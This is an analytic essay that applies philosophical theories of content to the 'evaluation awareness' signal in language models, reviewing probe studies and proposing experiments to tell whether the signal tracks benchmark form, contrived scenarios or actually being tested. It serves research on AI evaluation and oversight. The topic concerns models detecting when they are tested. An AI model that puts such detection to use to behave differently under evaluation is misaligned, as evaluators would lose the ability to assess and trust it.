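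Changing the measure of correlation rarely helps. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, then 240 combinations of them, and none could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. Much of the proof rests on a formula for what happens when F screens T off from R:

Pr(R | T) − Pr(R) = [Pr(F | T) − Pr(F)] × [Pr(R | F) − Pr(R)] / (1 − Pr(F))

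With the figures above, a test raises the probability of a high signal by 0.4 × 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.36, while test-like form raises it by 0.45. The nearer cause always raises the probability more, as long as some tests lack the form. Roche and Sober found another theory, which compares squared probabilities and avoids both problems, but they don't recommend it. It fails once they require each alternative cause to raise the probability of the state.

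One of their eight theories does escape the distality problem. On this theory, a state is about whichever candidate is most probable given that state. When half of all prompts are tests, a high signal makes test-like form 95% probable and being tested 86% probable, so the state is still about the form. But if evaluators sent 99% of all prompts and both links stayed as reliable as before, the probabilities given a high signal would be 99.4% for test-like form and 99.8% for a test. The content would switch to *being tested* even though the model hadn't changed. Artiga and Sebastián object to this kind of dependence on base rates, comparing it to changing what a frog's brain state is about by killing some bees. The theory also fails the disjunction problem, because "A or B" is never less probable than A.

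Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding function to the theory, since a state might correlate best with something near and still have the function of representing something far. They acknowledge that if function determines how distant the represented thing is, often contrary to what the correlations suggest, it is no longer obvious what information contributes to the theory. The proposals below all use function in some way, but differ over what else a state needs in order to represent something far rather than near.

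### Information that runs one way

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't distinguish causes from effects. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander instead uses a notion of information that depends on the direction of causation. A worm-shaped image carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the image. As Garson explains the rule, when one candidate for the content carries information about another but not the reverse, the content is the second, more distal candidate.

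The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related condition in terms of means and ends. If natural selection favoured a toad's visual system for responding both to worms and to retinal images, it favoured the response to images because that was a means of responding to worms. The reverse doesn't hold, since toads don't respond to their retinal images by responding to worms. Under this condition, the only candidates for content are things the system was selected for responding to.

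Under this restriction, the signal is about tests if training favoured responding to tests and the model did so by responding to lettered options. But if training only ever favoured responding to the options, perhaps because noticing them helps to predict that a letter comes next, then the response serves no further end and the signal is about *benchmark form*. We can use the asymmetry to decide which way to move along the chain, provided that training gave the model a reason to be sensitive to something further along.

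Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) argues that Neander's theory can't account for the distance of perceptual content. In the thought experiment that Garson retells, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads evolve to snap at red insects because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium but not the reverse, so on Neander's theory the toad's state is about potassium. This is the wrong result for Neander, who wanted perceptual states to be about surface properties such as shape and movement. Someone who thinks the model's representation is about being tested would welcome it. Being a test is about as hidden as a property of a prompt can be, like the potassium in the insect, and lettered options are a visible sign of it, like the redness.

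Neander also had a way of deciding which property of a thing a state responds to, and it gives much less support to *being tested* as the content. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* explains it with two counterfactuals. T5(2) cells would have fired if a piece of cardboard with a worm's shape and movement had gone past, but not if food without that shape and movement had. So the cells respond to worms because of their shape and movement, not because worms are food.

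We can make the same comparison for how a prompt was produced. The novelist made up a situation for a message to a fictional mail assistant with no test in mind, whereas a test built from real user messages is a test without a made-up situation. If the signal is high on the novelist's message and low on the replayed user messages, the counterfactuals favour *constructed scenario* over *being tested*. But if an authentic message with the same odd plot also raised the signal, they would favour *looks contrived* over *constructed scenario*.

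### Many routes to one state

The data-processing inequality applies to F only if F includes everything in the text through which tests affect the signal, so it need not hold for a single cue. Suppose half of all prompts are tests, and each test contains exactly one of three cues, equally often: lettered options, implausible emails, or an announcement that an evaluation is under way. One in ten ordinary prompts also contains one of these cues, with the three again equally common. The signal is high exactly when a prompt contains a cue.

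| Candidate content | Probability given a high signal | Mutual information with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 33% | 0.18 bits |
| Being tested | 91% | 0.76 bits |
| Any of the three cues | 100% | 0.99 bits |

As a candidate for the representation's content, *being tested* scores far higher than lettered options, and it would outscore either of the other two cues by the same margin. Only the disjunction of all three cues scores higher. Roche and Sober note the same pattern for an object that produces different retinal states on different occasions.

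Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) builds a solution on cases like this, but it begins with a case the solution can't handle. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate local magnetic north. Dretske saw no principled way to choose between these functions when only one route leads from the environment to the state. The same problem arises for a direction in a language model that only multiple-choice formatting can raise.

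In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same internal state. The state can't be about one of these cues rather than the other, because both are equally good candidates. The snake seems to be the only choice that isn't arbitrary.

Someone can still reply that the rat's state is about "snake-sight or snake-sound". Dretske answered that some animals can learn new cues. If the rat also learns to use the smell of a snake, the list of triggers grows, and it may grow again. The list is finite at any moment, but no fixed list describes what the state has been about all along, while "snake" does.

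Loewer objected in 1987 that learning stops when the animal dies, which completes the list of cues. For a language model, the list is complete much earlier, when the developer freezes the weights. Garson replies by amending Dretske's account, using a theory that ties content to a mechanism's function. The rat has a mechanism whose function is to produce the state in response to whatever cues learning recruits, but none whose function is to produce it in response to a particular list. This remains true after the rat dies.

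The amendment would also cover a frozen model if training had given it such a mechanism. So Dretske's proposal supports content beyond the text only if several quite different cues lead to the same state and the model can link new cues to that state. Even then, that content might be *constructed scenario*, since invented prompts can also carry many different cues.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the worry that a learning requirement rules out definite content in innate perceptual systems, and Dretske later dropped the requirement as a general condition on content. This is less of a problem for a language model, which has no built-in response to tests before training. Still, the worry shows that a failure to recruit new cues would remove one argument that the signal isn't about the text, but wouldn't prove that it is.

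### Constancy, naturalness and immediacy

Schulte tries to solve the distality problem with perceptual constancies. A constancy mechanism produces the same representation while the input varies widely, as when a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you. In Schulte's toad example, quoted by Balthazar, a prey item one centimetre high produces T5(2) activity whether it is far away, with an image spanning 2 degrees, or very close, with an image spanning 32 degrees. The object is normally present when the cells fire, but no single type of image is, so the visual system has the function of responding to the object.

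Two further conditions are meant to handle what this leaves open. *Naturalness* requires the content to be the least disjunctive of the state's normal causes, which excludes "an image of 2 degrees or of 3 degrees or…". *Immediacy* requires the content to be the nearest cause when several are equally natural, so the toad's state in the potassium story is about a red speck.

Balthazar shows that the capacity for constancy isn't enough. A species might have a visual system that could track an object under many kinds of light, even though its ancestors lived under only one. Each object then produced just one pattern of light at the eye throughout the period that gave the system its function. The pattern was present whenever the object was, so nothing favours the object over the pattern as what the system represents. The lighting must have varied during that period. Similarly, a language model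 doesn't satisfy Schulte's account just because it happens to group three kinds of test together after training. It must have encountered varied tests while training was shaping the state.

Balthazar also has a larger objection, drawn from the chemistry and psychophysics of colour. Balthazar argues that even where the light varies, all the normal cases share some proximal stimulation, so the content is indeterminate again.

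This objection may be more serious for text than for colour. Lettered options, implausible emails and announcements look unrelated, but they might share a textual quality, such as stating a problem more completely and neatly than people with real problems usually do. If they do, *looks contrived* is a natural candidate close to the signal, and immediacy makes it the content. Being "text of the kind that usually occurs in tests" should not count as such a quality. It sounds like a single property only because the description mentions tests. If it were natural enough, "image of the kind that worms usually produce" would be too, and the toad's state would be about its retina after all.

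If no textual quality unites the cues, and both *constructed scenario* and *being tested* are natural enough, the immediacy condition favours *constructed scenario*, because a tester decides to test before writing the prompt. Schulte's account is therefore unlikely to select *being tested* as the content, even when constancy places the content beyond the text. The account also may not apply to the signal, since it covers only perceptual representations and it is unclear whether a state in a language model's middle layers is one.

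Garson thinks Dretske's older account is better. Constancy mechanisms are one way of getting from many inputs to one state, but the kangaroo rat's combination of sight and sound is another, and Schulte's argument works equally well for both. Garson compares Schulte to someone who argues that knowledge requires *justified* true belief when their reasons support only true belief. Schulte could reply that he set out to explain only perception. Garson answers that a more general account is better, other things being equal, because it shows what apparently different cases have in common.

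Garson also calls the naturalness condition ad hoc because it gets the right result by requiring it, whereas Dretske just points to something that certain animals can do. Garson argues that the immediacy condition solves a different problem. Redness and richness in potassium are both properties of the insect, so choosing between them is a vertical question, which a theory of distance needn't answer.

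Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms are mistaken and that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable. He gives two reasons, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. Both have counterparts in a language model. We would need experiments to find out whether a model recruits new cues to an existing state, and it may do so rarely. If each new cue changes what the mechanism has the function of responding to, recruitment might replace the signal's content instead of revealing the content it already had. Garson's amendment assumes that one function persists throughout, which would need its own evidence.

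Much of this dispute matters less for a text-only model than for a toad. Such a model has only one channel of input, so Schulte's restriction to a single sense excludes nothing. The two accounts would give different answers for a model that also reads images, if a typed exam question and a photograph of an exam paper raised the same signal. Garson seems right that the appeal to naturalness is ad hoc unless it has more support than the results it gives. But relying on recruitment leaves a gap too, since many perceptual states with an obvious distal content don't seem to recruit anything.

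### What would count in a language model

To show constancy, researchers would have to find one state that the model reaches whether the prompt contains lettered options, implausible emails or an explicit announcement of a test. A probe trained on all three kinds of prompt can't show this. If the model had three unrelated detectors, one for each cue, the probe could add up their outputs and produce a single score even though the model had no single state. It would be better to fit a direction on one cue and measure it on the other two without refitting. The results for each cue would then matter much more than the average.

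The state must also affect the output as a single state. Dretske required that the various inputs lead to "one output-determining state", as Garson quotes him. Suppose later layers make the model choose a letter when it sees lettered options and write more cautiously when it sees implausible emails. If nothing common to the two cases affects the output, the shared direction may be a by-product.

For constancy, a system that tracks size must give the same response to one object at different distances, and different responses to a small near object and a large far one whose images are the same size. Balthazar describes the equivalent for colour, where a white object in dim light can send the eye light of the same intensity as a grey object in bright light, but the two should still look different. A state that only groups inputs together meets only the first requirement.

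For the signal, this means keeping the cue and changing the evidence about its source. For example, the photosynthesis question with its four options could follow a paragraph in which a student complains about tomorrow's exam and asks for an explanation. The signal should fall if it tracks testing, but stay high if it tracks *benchmark form*, since the question itself is unchanged. A second version could replace the student's paragraph with one of similar length and style in which a lecturer is collecting answers from several chatbots to compare them. A signal that falls for the student and rises for the lecturer would be using the surrounding text somewhat as vision uses the surrounding scene. It would still miss a test that left no trace in the text, but every mechanism for constancy depends on evidence.

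Testing for recruitment requires a cue that previously had no connection with tests. The quickest way is to teach the cue within the prompt. The experimenter tells the model that evaluation messages always carry the heading "Harbour" and customers' messages never do, then presents a plain request with that heading. The control reverses the rule, so that customers' messages always carry the heading and evaluation messages never do. Both versions contain the word "evaluation", so if the signal is high in one and low in the other, that word can't explain the difference. The set of prompts that raise the signal doesn't grow during this experiment, but Garson's amended account doesn't require it to. The experiment looks for a mechanism that connects new cues to an old state.

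Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, can add a cue in the stronger sense. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on students' multiple-choice questions that carry the heading, with surrounding text that makes clear nobody is testing the model. They could fine-tune another copy on plain-prose tests that carry the same heading and are described as tests in the text. They would then present the heading alone to each copy and measure activation along the direction they had fitted *before* the fine-tuning. If only the first copy responds, the heading has become a cue for a state about form. If only the second responds, that is evidence for content beyond form, though the content could still be *constructed scenario* unless the plain-prose tests use real messages.

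Fine-tuning can connect almost any phrase to almost any state if the training directly rewards that connection. A developer who trained the model to raise the signal at the word "Harbour" would learn nothing about what the signal represents. Recruitment is informative when the model extends the state to a new cue without such a reward, just as the rat learns to treat the smell as a cue from its encounters with snakes, not from a trainer.

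### How far back content could run

Any argument that the representation is about something beyond the text of the prompt has to say where in the chain of causes its content stops. In a safety test before a release, the signal is caused by an evaluator's intention to test the model, and further back there may be a company's plan to release the model, a budget and a board meeting. Causing the signal isn't enough to make something part of its content, since the egg a worm hatched from is also a cause of the toad's state, and nobody thinks that state is about the egg.

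Neander's asymmetry doesn't stop the regress by itself, because the intention to test carries information about the release plan in the same one-way sense that the prompt's form carries information about the intention. Only the requirement that selection favoured a response to the more distal thing can stop the regress.

Dretske's many routes help a little more, because they let us compare tests with different histories. Academics test models that nobody is about to release, and hobbyists test old ones. If the signal is also high on their prompts, the cases share an intention to test but not a plan to release. But if every test that shaped the signal had come before a release, the plan and the intention would have been present equally often, and we couldn't use the many routes to tell which one the signal is about.

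Schulte's immediacy condition has a use here that Garson's criticism doesn't affect. Garson could treat the choice between redness and potassium as a question about properties because both belong to one insect. But an egg and a worm are different objects, and a board's plan and an evaluator's intention are different events, so by Garson's own definition, choosing between them is a question of distance. Dretske's account needs either a preference for the nearer common cause here or an appeal to function that gives the same result.

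"The release decision" can also mean the decision the company makes after seeing the results. Like the grading, that decision comes after the activation, so on a purely causal theory the representation can't be about it. The closest such a theory can get to *being tested* is that someone chose this prompt to assess the model.

A different approach starts from what the rest of the system does with the state. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* illustrates it with dragonflies, whose target-detecting neurons steer them so well that they catch their prey about 95% of the time. Following Ruth Millikan, we take it as given that the neurons are active and ask what else had to be true for the resulting flight to end in a meal. A mosquito had to be there. The pattern of light on the retina isn't part of the answer, because it explains the neurons' activity, which we have already taken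 as given. For a language model, we take a high signal as given and ask what else had to be true of the prompt for the model's response to succeed in training. If the response was to answer with a letter, the presence of lettered options is enough to explain its success, without reference to the evaluator's intention or the release plan.

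## What training gave the signal the function of tracking

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. On the usual account of biological function, this history makes pumping the heart's function, and a heart too diseased to pump still has that function. Teleosemantics applies the same idea to content, holding that a state is about whatever natural selection, learning or training gave it the function of tracking. The state misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

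For the evaluation-awareness representation, this means asking why the model has the signal as well as what raises it today. A researcher with only the finished weights may be unable to answer, because two identical networks with different training histories could differ in content. A creature with no history of selection would have no content, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls "an arguably bad result". Language models have such a history, and their developers know a good deal about it.

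### Producers and consumers

Some versions of teleosemantics, including Neander's, hold that a state is about whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things and has never responded to their nutritional value. On these versions, the frog's state is therefore about something small, dark and moving, even though snapping at it only helped when it was food.

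Millikan looks instead at the state's consumers, the systems that use it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash is about danger. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) describe the general scheme as a sender and a receiver that have adapted to each other, where the receiver's function determines what the signal has to correspond to. One consumer of the frog's state is its digestive system, which benefited only when there was food where the frog snapped, so on this version the state is about frog food. In a language model, the earlier layers produce the signal and the later layers use it. The same training adjusts both, so they plausibly count as adapted to each other.

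Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show how much the two versions can differ. The kimu inherit a mechanism that reacts to red, and they enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mechanism spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu's state is about red on Neander's version and about there being fewer snorf in that direction on Millikan's. Millikan accepts this result, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

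A signal could have the same kind of history. Suppose it responds to tidy formatting, and later layers use it to make the model answer with a bare letter. Those answers succeeded in training because a program was checking for the letter. The signal is then about the formatting on Neander's version, and about the checking on Millikan's.

Grading happens too late to cause the signal. Consumer theories also avoid this problem for *being tested*, because a later event can still explain why a response succeeded. Millikan points out that tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow.

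Nicholas Shea's theory extends this approach to learning within a single system. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explains that, on this theory, an outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of the same kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that produces it. The reinforcement can come from natural selection, a contribution to the system's own survival, or learning from feedback. A state's content then depends on which correspondence between the state and the world explains these successes.

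### Training as selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give a language model's internal states content of this kind. On their account, a state must carry information about something, and a selection process must have kept the state because carrying that information helped. Their main example is the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If developers reward accurate answers, the states that help produce them persist because they carry information about the world. They add, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board.

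Other philosophers have drawn the same comparison. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a model's weights as evolving under pressure to reduce error, much as biological traits evolve under natural selection. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the idea in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to explain how a model's internal state can be wrong. On their account, a state whose function is to represent one thing is wrong when something else activates it.

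Unlike evolution, training usually adjusts a single set of weights, with no population of rival models that leave more or fewer descendants. This difference probably doesn't matter much. Garson has proposed that keeping some connections and losing others should count as selection even when nothing reproduces, and on Shea's account learning from feedback is enough to give a signal a function even if it doesn't count as selection.

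In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) raises two more serious objections. The first, which follows an earlier argument by Patrick Butlin, is that predicting the next word concerns only relations among words. A model could become very good at it even if it were trained on an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. The second is that fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model content it would otherwise lack, since GPT-3 was already impressive without fine-tuning.

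The second objection is weaker when applied to a single signal, because the signal's role could come from later training even if most of the model's ability comes from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière also write, in a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. Whether or not this is a problem in general, it matters for the signal because raters can pass on only the distinctions they make. If they can't tell an invented complaint from a real one, their ratings can't teach a model to tell them apart. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects more broadly that teleosemantics and its main rivals presuppose a system already organised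 to represent. If Wu is right, a training history could at most help to choose between possible contents for a signal that already represents something.

### The frog and the fly

Fodor objected in 1990 that functions are too coarse to fix content. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. The frog then snaps on the same occasions whether we describe its detector's function as tracking flies or as tracking small, dark, moving things, so both are equally useful and selection doesn't favour either description. *Making AI Intelligible* repeats the objection in its discussion of content in AI systems.

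The usual reply is that selection *for* a property depends on what that property causes. The heart's pumping and thumping always occurred together, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This reply works for hearts, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, where the fly's look and its nutritional value both play a causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. This increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope reach higher ground and richer pasture, and all of these effects helped the gene to spread. Similarly, training could have favoured a signal both because it responded to lettered options and because this response led to a better score.

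The arithmetic of training makes Fodor's point quite literal. Suppose a state s is a weighted sum of features that earlier layers have extracted from the text:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. After each example, training changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = −η · (∂L/∂s) · xᵢ

where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂s is how fast the loss would rise if s rose. Let x₁ stand for lettered options and x₂ for a question that makes sense on its own. If the two features have the same value in every example, their weights change by the same amount every time, and training never favours one over the other. If they often come apart and only one goes with a lower loss, their weights diverge.

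No input variable xᵢ stands for *being tested*, or for any other fact about a prompt's origin or purpose. Such a fact can affect training only by changing the text or the loss. So for each fact the signal might track, we need to know whether it varied during training and whether that variation affected what succeeded.

### What pretraining rewarded

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text from the ones before it. The loss for a token is −log P(token | preceding text), which is small when the model gave that token a high probability. Williams stresses that the model succeeds by predicting probable text, whether or not it is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a pretrained model that continued "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still succeed at its task.

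Beckmann and Queloz explain that a model learns to distinguish two kinds of context when doing so improves its predictions. Recognising exam-like text does this. After four lettered options, a web page often continues with an answer key or another question, whereas a chat log continues with a reply and a novel with more story. A state that marks exam-like text therefore improves prediction whether or not anyone ever sits the exam. This favours *benchmark form*, or something slightly broader about genre, as the signal's content.

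Pretraining may also have favored tracking *constructed scenario* to some degree. Suppose two documents open with the same email about a fraud, but one comes from a company's archive and the other from a thriller. The thriller is more likely to continue with a confrontation, so a document's origin affects which prediction succeeds, just as two identical specks can differ in whether they feed the frog. On a consumer theory, the signal could therefore represent something beyond the text. But a true account of a fraud, written in the style of a thriller, may also continue like a thriller. In that case, the prediction succeeds because of the genre, not because the events were invented.

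Williams suggests deciding between such explanations by adjusting a model's activations to match one candidate structure more closely, doing the same for its rival, and comparing how much each change improves performance. For a pretrained model, performance has to mean the probability it gives to the actual text. To test the signal this way, researchers would adjust it to track more closely which passages were really invented, then separately adjust it to track which passages look invented. If the first change improved prediction more, that would support *constructed scenario*.

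*Being tested* did not vary in pretraining, since training scores the model's prediction of every token. But the training text contains papers that print benchmark questions beside models' answers, reports on safety tests, and stories in which engineers test a machine. An internal state that marks "people are testing an AI in this document" would help the model predict how these texts continue. However, that state would be about the AI in the document, not the model processing the text. To represent *being tested*, the model must also represent itself as that AI.

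### What reinforcement learning rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human feedback, raters first compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. Other tasks use a program that checks the answer against a key or runs the model's code. Williams argues that feedback from raters changes what counts as success, because it can reject a false or incoherent answer *for* being false or incoherent. Williams doesn't discuss evaluation awareness, but the same reasoning suggests an argument about it:

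1. In reinforcement learning, an episode changes the weights only if something scores it.
2. So every episode that shaped the signal had a score.
3. So *being tested*, in the sense that something would grade the answer, was equally true when the signal was high and when it was low.
4. A condition that is always present can't explain why a high signal helped in some episodes and a low signal in others.
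5. So reinforcement learning didn't give the signal the function of tracking *being tested*.

This argument extrapolates from Williams's account, and each step needs checking. Someone could object to the third step that a training score isn't really a test, because developers use it to change the model, not to assess it. If so, *being tested* was false in every episode, which means it still didn't vary.

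The fourth step holds despite an apparent counterexample, in which every speck a frog ever sees is a fly. Being food never varies among those specks, yet it still explains why snapping at them worked. But food varies between the times when the frog's detector fires and the times when it doesn't, whereas grading goes on whether or not the model's signal fires. Grading is therefore more like gravity. Frogs need gravity to survive, but Millikan leaves it out of the content of their states because it doesn't explain the success of the systems that use those states.

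The first step has some apparent exceptions. Developers may train on ordinary conversations that users have rated, but unrated conversations contribute no reward. Developers may also write prompts that tell the model nobody is watching. These prompts change what the text says about observation, but the model is still graded, so training on them could at most make the signal track what the text claims.

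An exception is that developers compare several candidate models, on tests and perhaps in trial use, and release the one they prefer. If a candidate behaved well in both settings because it could tell them apart, they might choose it. This selection would involve both tests and ordinary use, but with so few candidates it is unlikely to explain why a model has one particular direction among thousands.

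What does vary in reinforcement learning is the kind of task and the kind of grader. Take the photosynthesis question, and let p be the probability, given its text, that a program will check for the right letter and not a reward model trained on human preferences. Suppose the program gives a bare "B" a score of 1 and an explained answer 0.8, because it sometimes fails to find the letter, while the reward model gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The expected scores are:

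bare letter: p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7p

explained answer: 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.1p

The bare letter does better when p is above 0.75. A state that tracks p would therefore help the model choose whether to give it, and on a consumer theory that state could be about the kind of grader. That content seems to be the closest reinforcement learning gets to *being tested*. It goes beyond *benchmark form* only if developers sometimes send identical questions to different graders, perhaps because one copy came from a question bank and the other from a chat log. If all questions with lettered options go to the program, the presence of those options explains the model's success just as well as the kind of grader does.

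Reinforcement learning gives *constructed scenario* less support than pretraining does. A grader that sees only the prompt and the answer has to give the same answer the same score whether the office worker's email thread is genuine or an identical invention. The frog's case is different because a fly and a pellet that look identical have different effects once swallowed. So with graders of this kind, reinforcement learning rewards a model for noticing that a prompt *looks contrived*, if that changes which answer is best, but not for noticing that someone made it up.

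| Candidate | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark form | Varied, and changed how the text was likely to continue | Varied, and often changed which answer scored well |
| Constructed scenario | Varied, and could change how identical openings continued | Varied, but didn't affect the score if the grader saw only the text |
| Being tested | Did not vary | Did not vary |

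Given this training history, a simple signal with a single function is most likely about form or genre, though *constructed scenario* is possible if pretraining gave the signal its function. The argument against *being tested* would fail for a model whose developers had rewarded it for correctly stating whether each prompt came from an evaluation, because the reward would then depend on where the prompt actually came from, even when two prompts had identical text.

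Different training stages may also have given the state different functions, in which case we need to know which stage counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" theories, on which recent selection determines a function. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Fine-tuning might similarly have given a new use to a state that pretraining built for exam-like text. Or the state might be more like an emu's vestigial wings, surviving because nothing in later training removed it. To test this, researchers could remove the direction while a model performs its reinforcement-learning tasks. If its scores didn't change, that would suggest the state wasn't useful in later training. If they fell only on questions with lettered answers, its use was probably narrow.

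### Combining concepts learned from text

A language model may still be able to represent *being tested*, since people think about many things that played no part in the selection of their thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots as horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so the desire has no history of selection. This is a problem for David Papineau's version of teleosemantics, which begins with the contents of whole beliefs and desires. It is less of a problem if only the simplest concepts need a history and we build the others from them, as we might build *bachelor* from *male*, *adult* and *not married*. The same approach explains how people can think about unicorns, though no unicorn ever helped to select the concept.

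A model could follow the same route. It might learn from text the concepts of assessment and of an AI system, and some way of marking the assistant in the present conversation as itself. Together, these would represent that someone is assessing this assistant, even though no contrast between tested and untested episodes had shaped the combination. If this is possible, the stage-by-stage argument limits only what a simple signal can be about.

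But the combination needs parts with suitable contents. If the assessment part only has the function of predicting exam-like text, combining it with a self-concept gives something like "this assistant is in exam-like text". To represent that the assistant is being assessed, the part must have the function of tracking assessment itself. Perhaps it acquired that function because keeping track of who was assessing whom helped to predict what people wrote next. This is plausible for long documents about exams and trials, though Grindrod would probably deny that prediction could give the part that function.

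The signal must also combine a state for assessment with a state for the assistant itself, and finding a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones doesn't show this. The concept *bachelor* applies to fewer people than *male* does, and a combined state should likewise respond to fewer prompts than the assessment state does. Suppose the model reads a teacher's account of marking exams, a user's account of a company testing a rival chatbot, and a message saying that an evaluator will score this assistant's reply. All three involve assessment, but only the last involves assessment of this assistant. If the signal is equally high on all three, it behaves like the assessment state alone. If it is high only on the last, and falls when researchers suppress either state, then it depends on both.

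## Which prompts activate the signal

The most direct way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked which kind each one was. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, who extended the method in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), report that the best AUROC among the nine models was 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts in which a model carries out a task with tools.

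A good score on this task shows that a model can tell one kind of document from another, but not that it represents its own situation as a test. The question also mentions evaluation, which may suggest the idea to the model. Both are reasons to look at activations.

### Directions that transfer between datasets

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The most useful one came from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation. The researchers made two copies of each question, one ending with "yes" and the other with "no", and took the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. They then tested this direction on 200 items labeled "testing" and 200 labeled "deployment" from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a collection of questions about what models know of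 themselves. The direction separated the two labels with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

The same direction also generalised best of the six they tried at separating benchmark questions from real users' messages. This transfer is more interesting than Devbunova's 98.8%, because both copies of each training question had the same two options, so the training contrast contained no difference in format. But the datasets used to check the transfer differ in many ways besides length and special characters. When real users asked mathematical or programming questions that looked like benchmark problems, such as finding the two elements of a list that don't repeat, parts of the prompt registered as test-like. These are errors if the direction represents being tested, but they may well be correct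 if it represents benchmark form.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar transfer with their announcements of a "real user" or an "AI evaluator". A direction from those announcements separated real chat messages from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in all six of their models. This is close to the comparison that a constancy argument needs, because they fitted the direction on one cue and measured it on prompts with others. In one model, Nemotron3-49B, the separation at the last token appeared only in the earliest layers, at about 0.8, and then dropped to around chance. Early layers can combine only limited information from across a prompt, so something near the end of the text may explain that result. In the two Olmo 3 models, the separation existed before any fine-tuning, as we would expect if predicting text is enough to produce a state that marks test-like text.

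Another early-layer result is even more clearly misleading. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports peak AUROCs between 0.586 and 0.873 for 11 models on the SAD items. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the peak of 0.754 comes at a relative depth of 0.021. The model has 48 layers, so this must be the first. The activations are taken before that layer's attention step, when each token's vector contains nothing from the other tokens, so averaging them over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count. The direction came from the tokens of answers such as "A" and "B", which at this point differ only by letter. A direction that apparently reflects only answer letters therefore puts a testing item and a deployment item in the same order about three times in four.

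The early peaks may arise because the two halves of the SAD set use different words. This seems simpler than the paper's tentative explanation, that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes the testing half as synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment half as real user requests. Noël built directions that carried no information about evaluation, and they still reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores. An AUROC of 0.75 on these items is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a difference in surface form.

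### Separating format from context

Devbunova made the most direct attempt to separate format from context, crossing two formats (benchmark and casual) with two contexts (evaluation and deployment). The benchmark items and chat messages from the original comparison fill two of the four cells. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, turn users' requests into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, leaving out requests that suited neither. The casual evaluation prompts are the opening turns of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

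Devbunova then trained two probes on the same model's activations. The standard probe's training data contained only benchmark items and chat messages. The paired probe's training data contained all four cells, so format no longer predicted the label. The figures are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
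|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening turns of dialogues | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages as benchmark items | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

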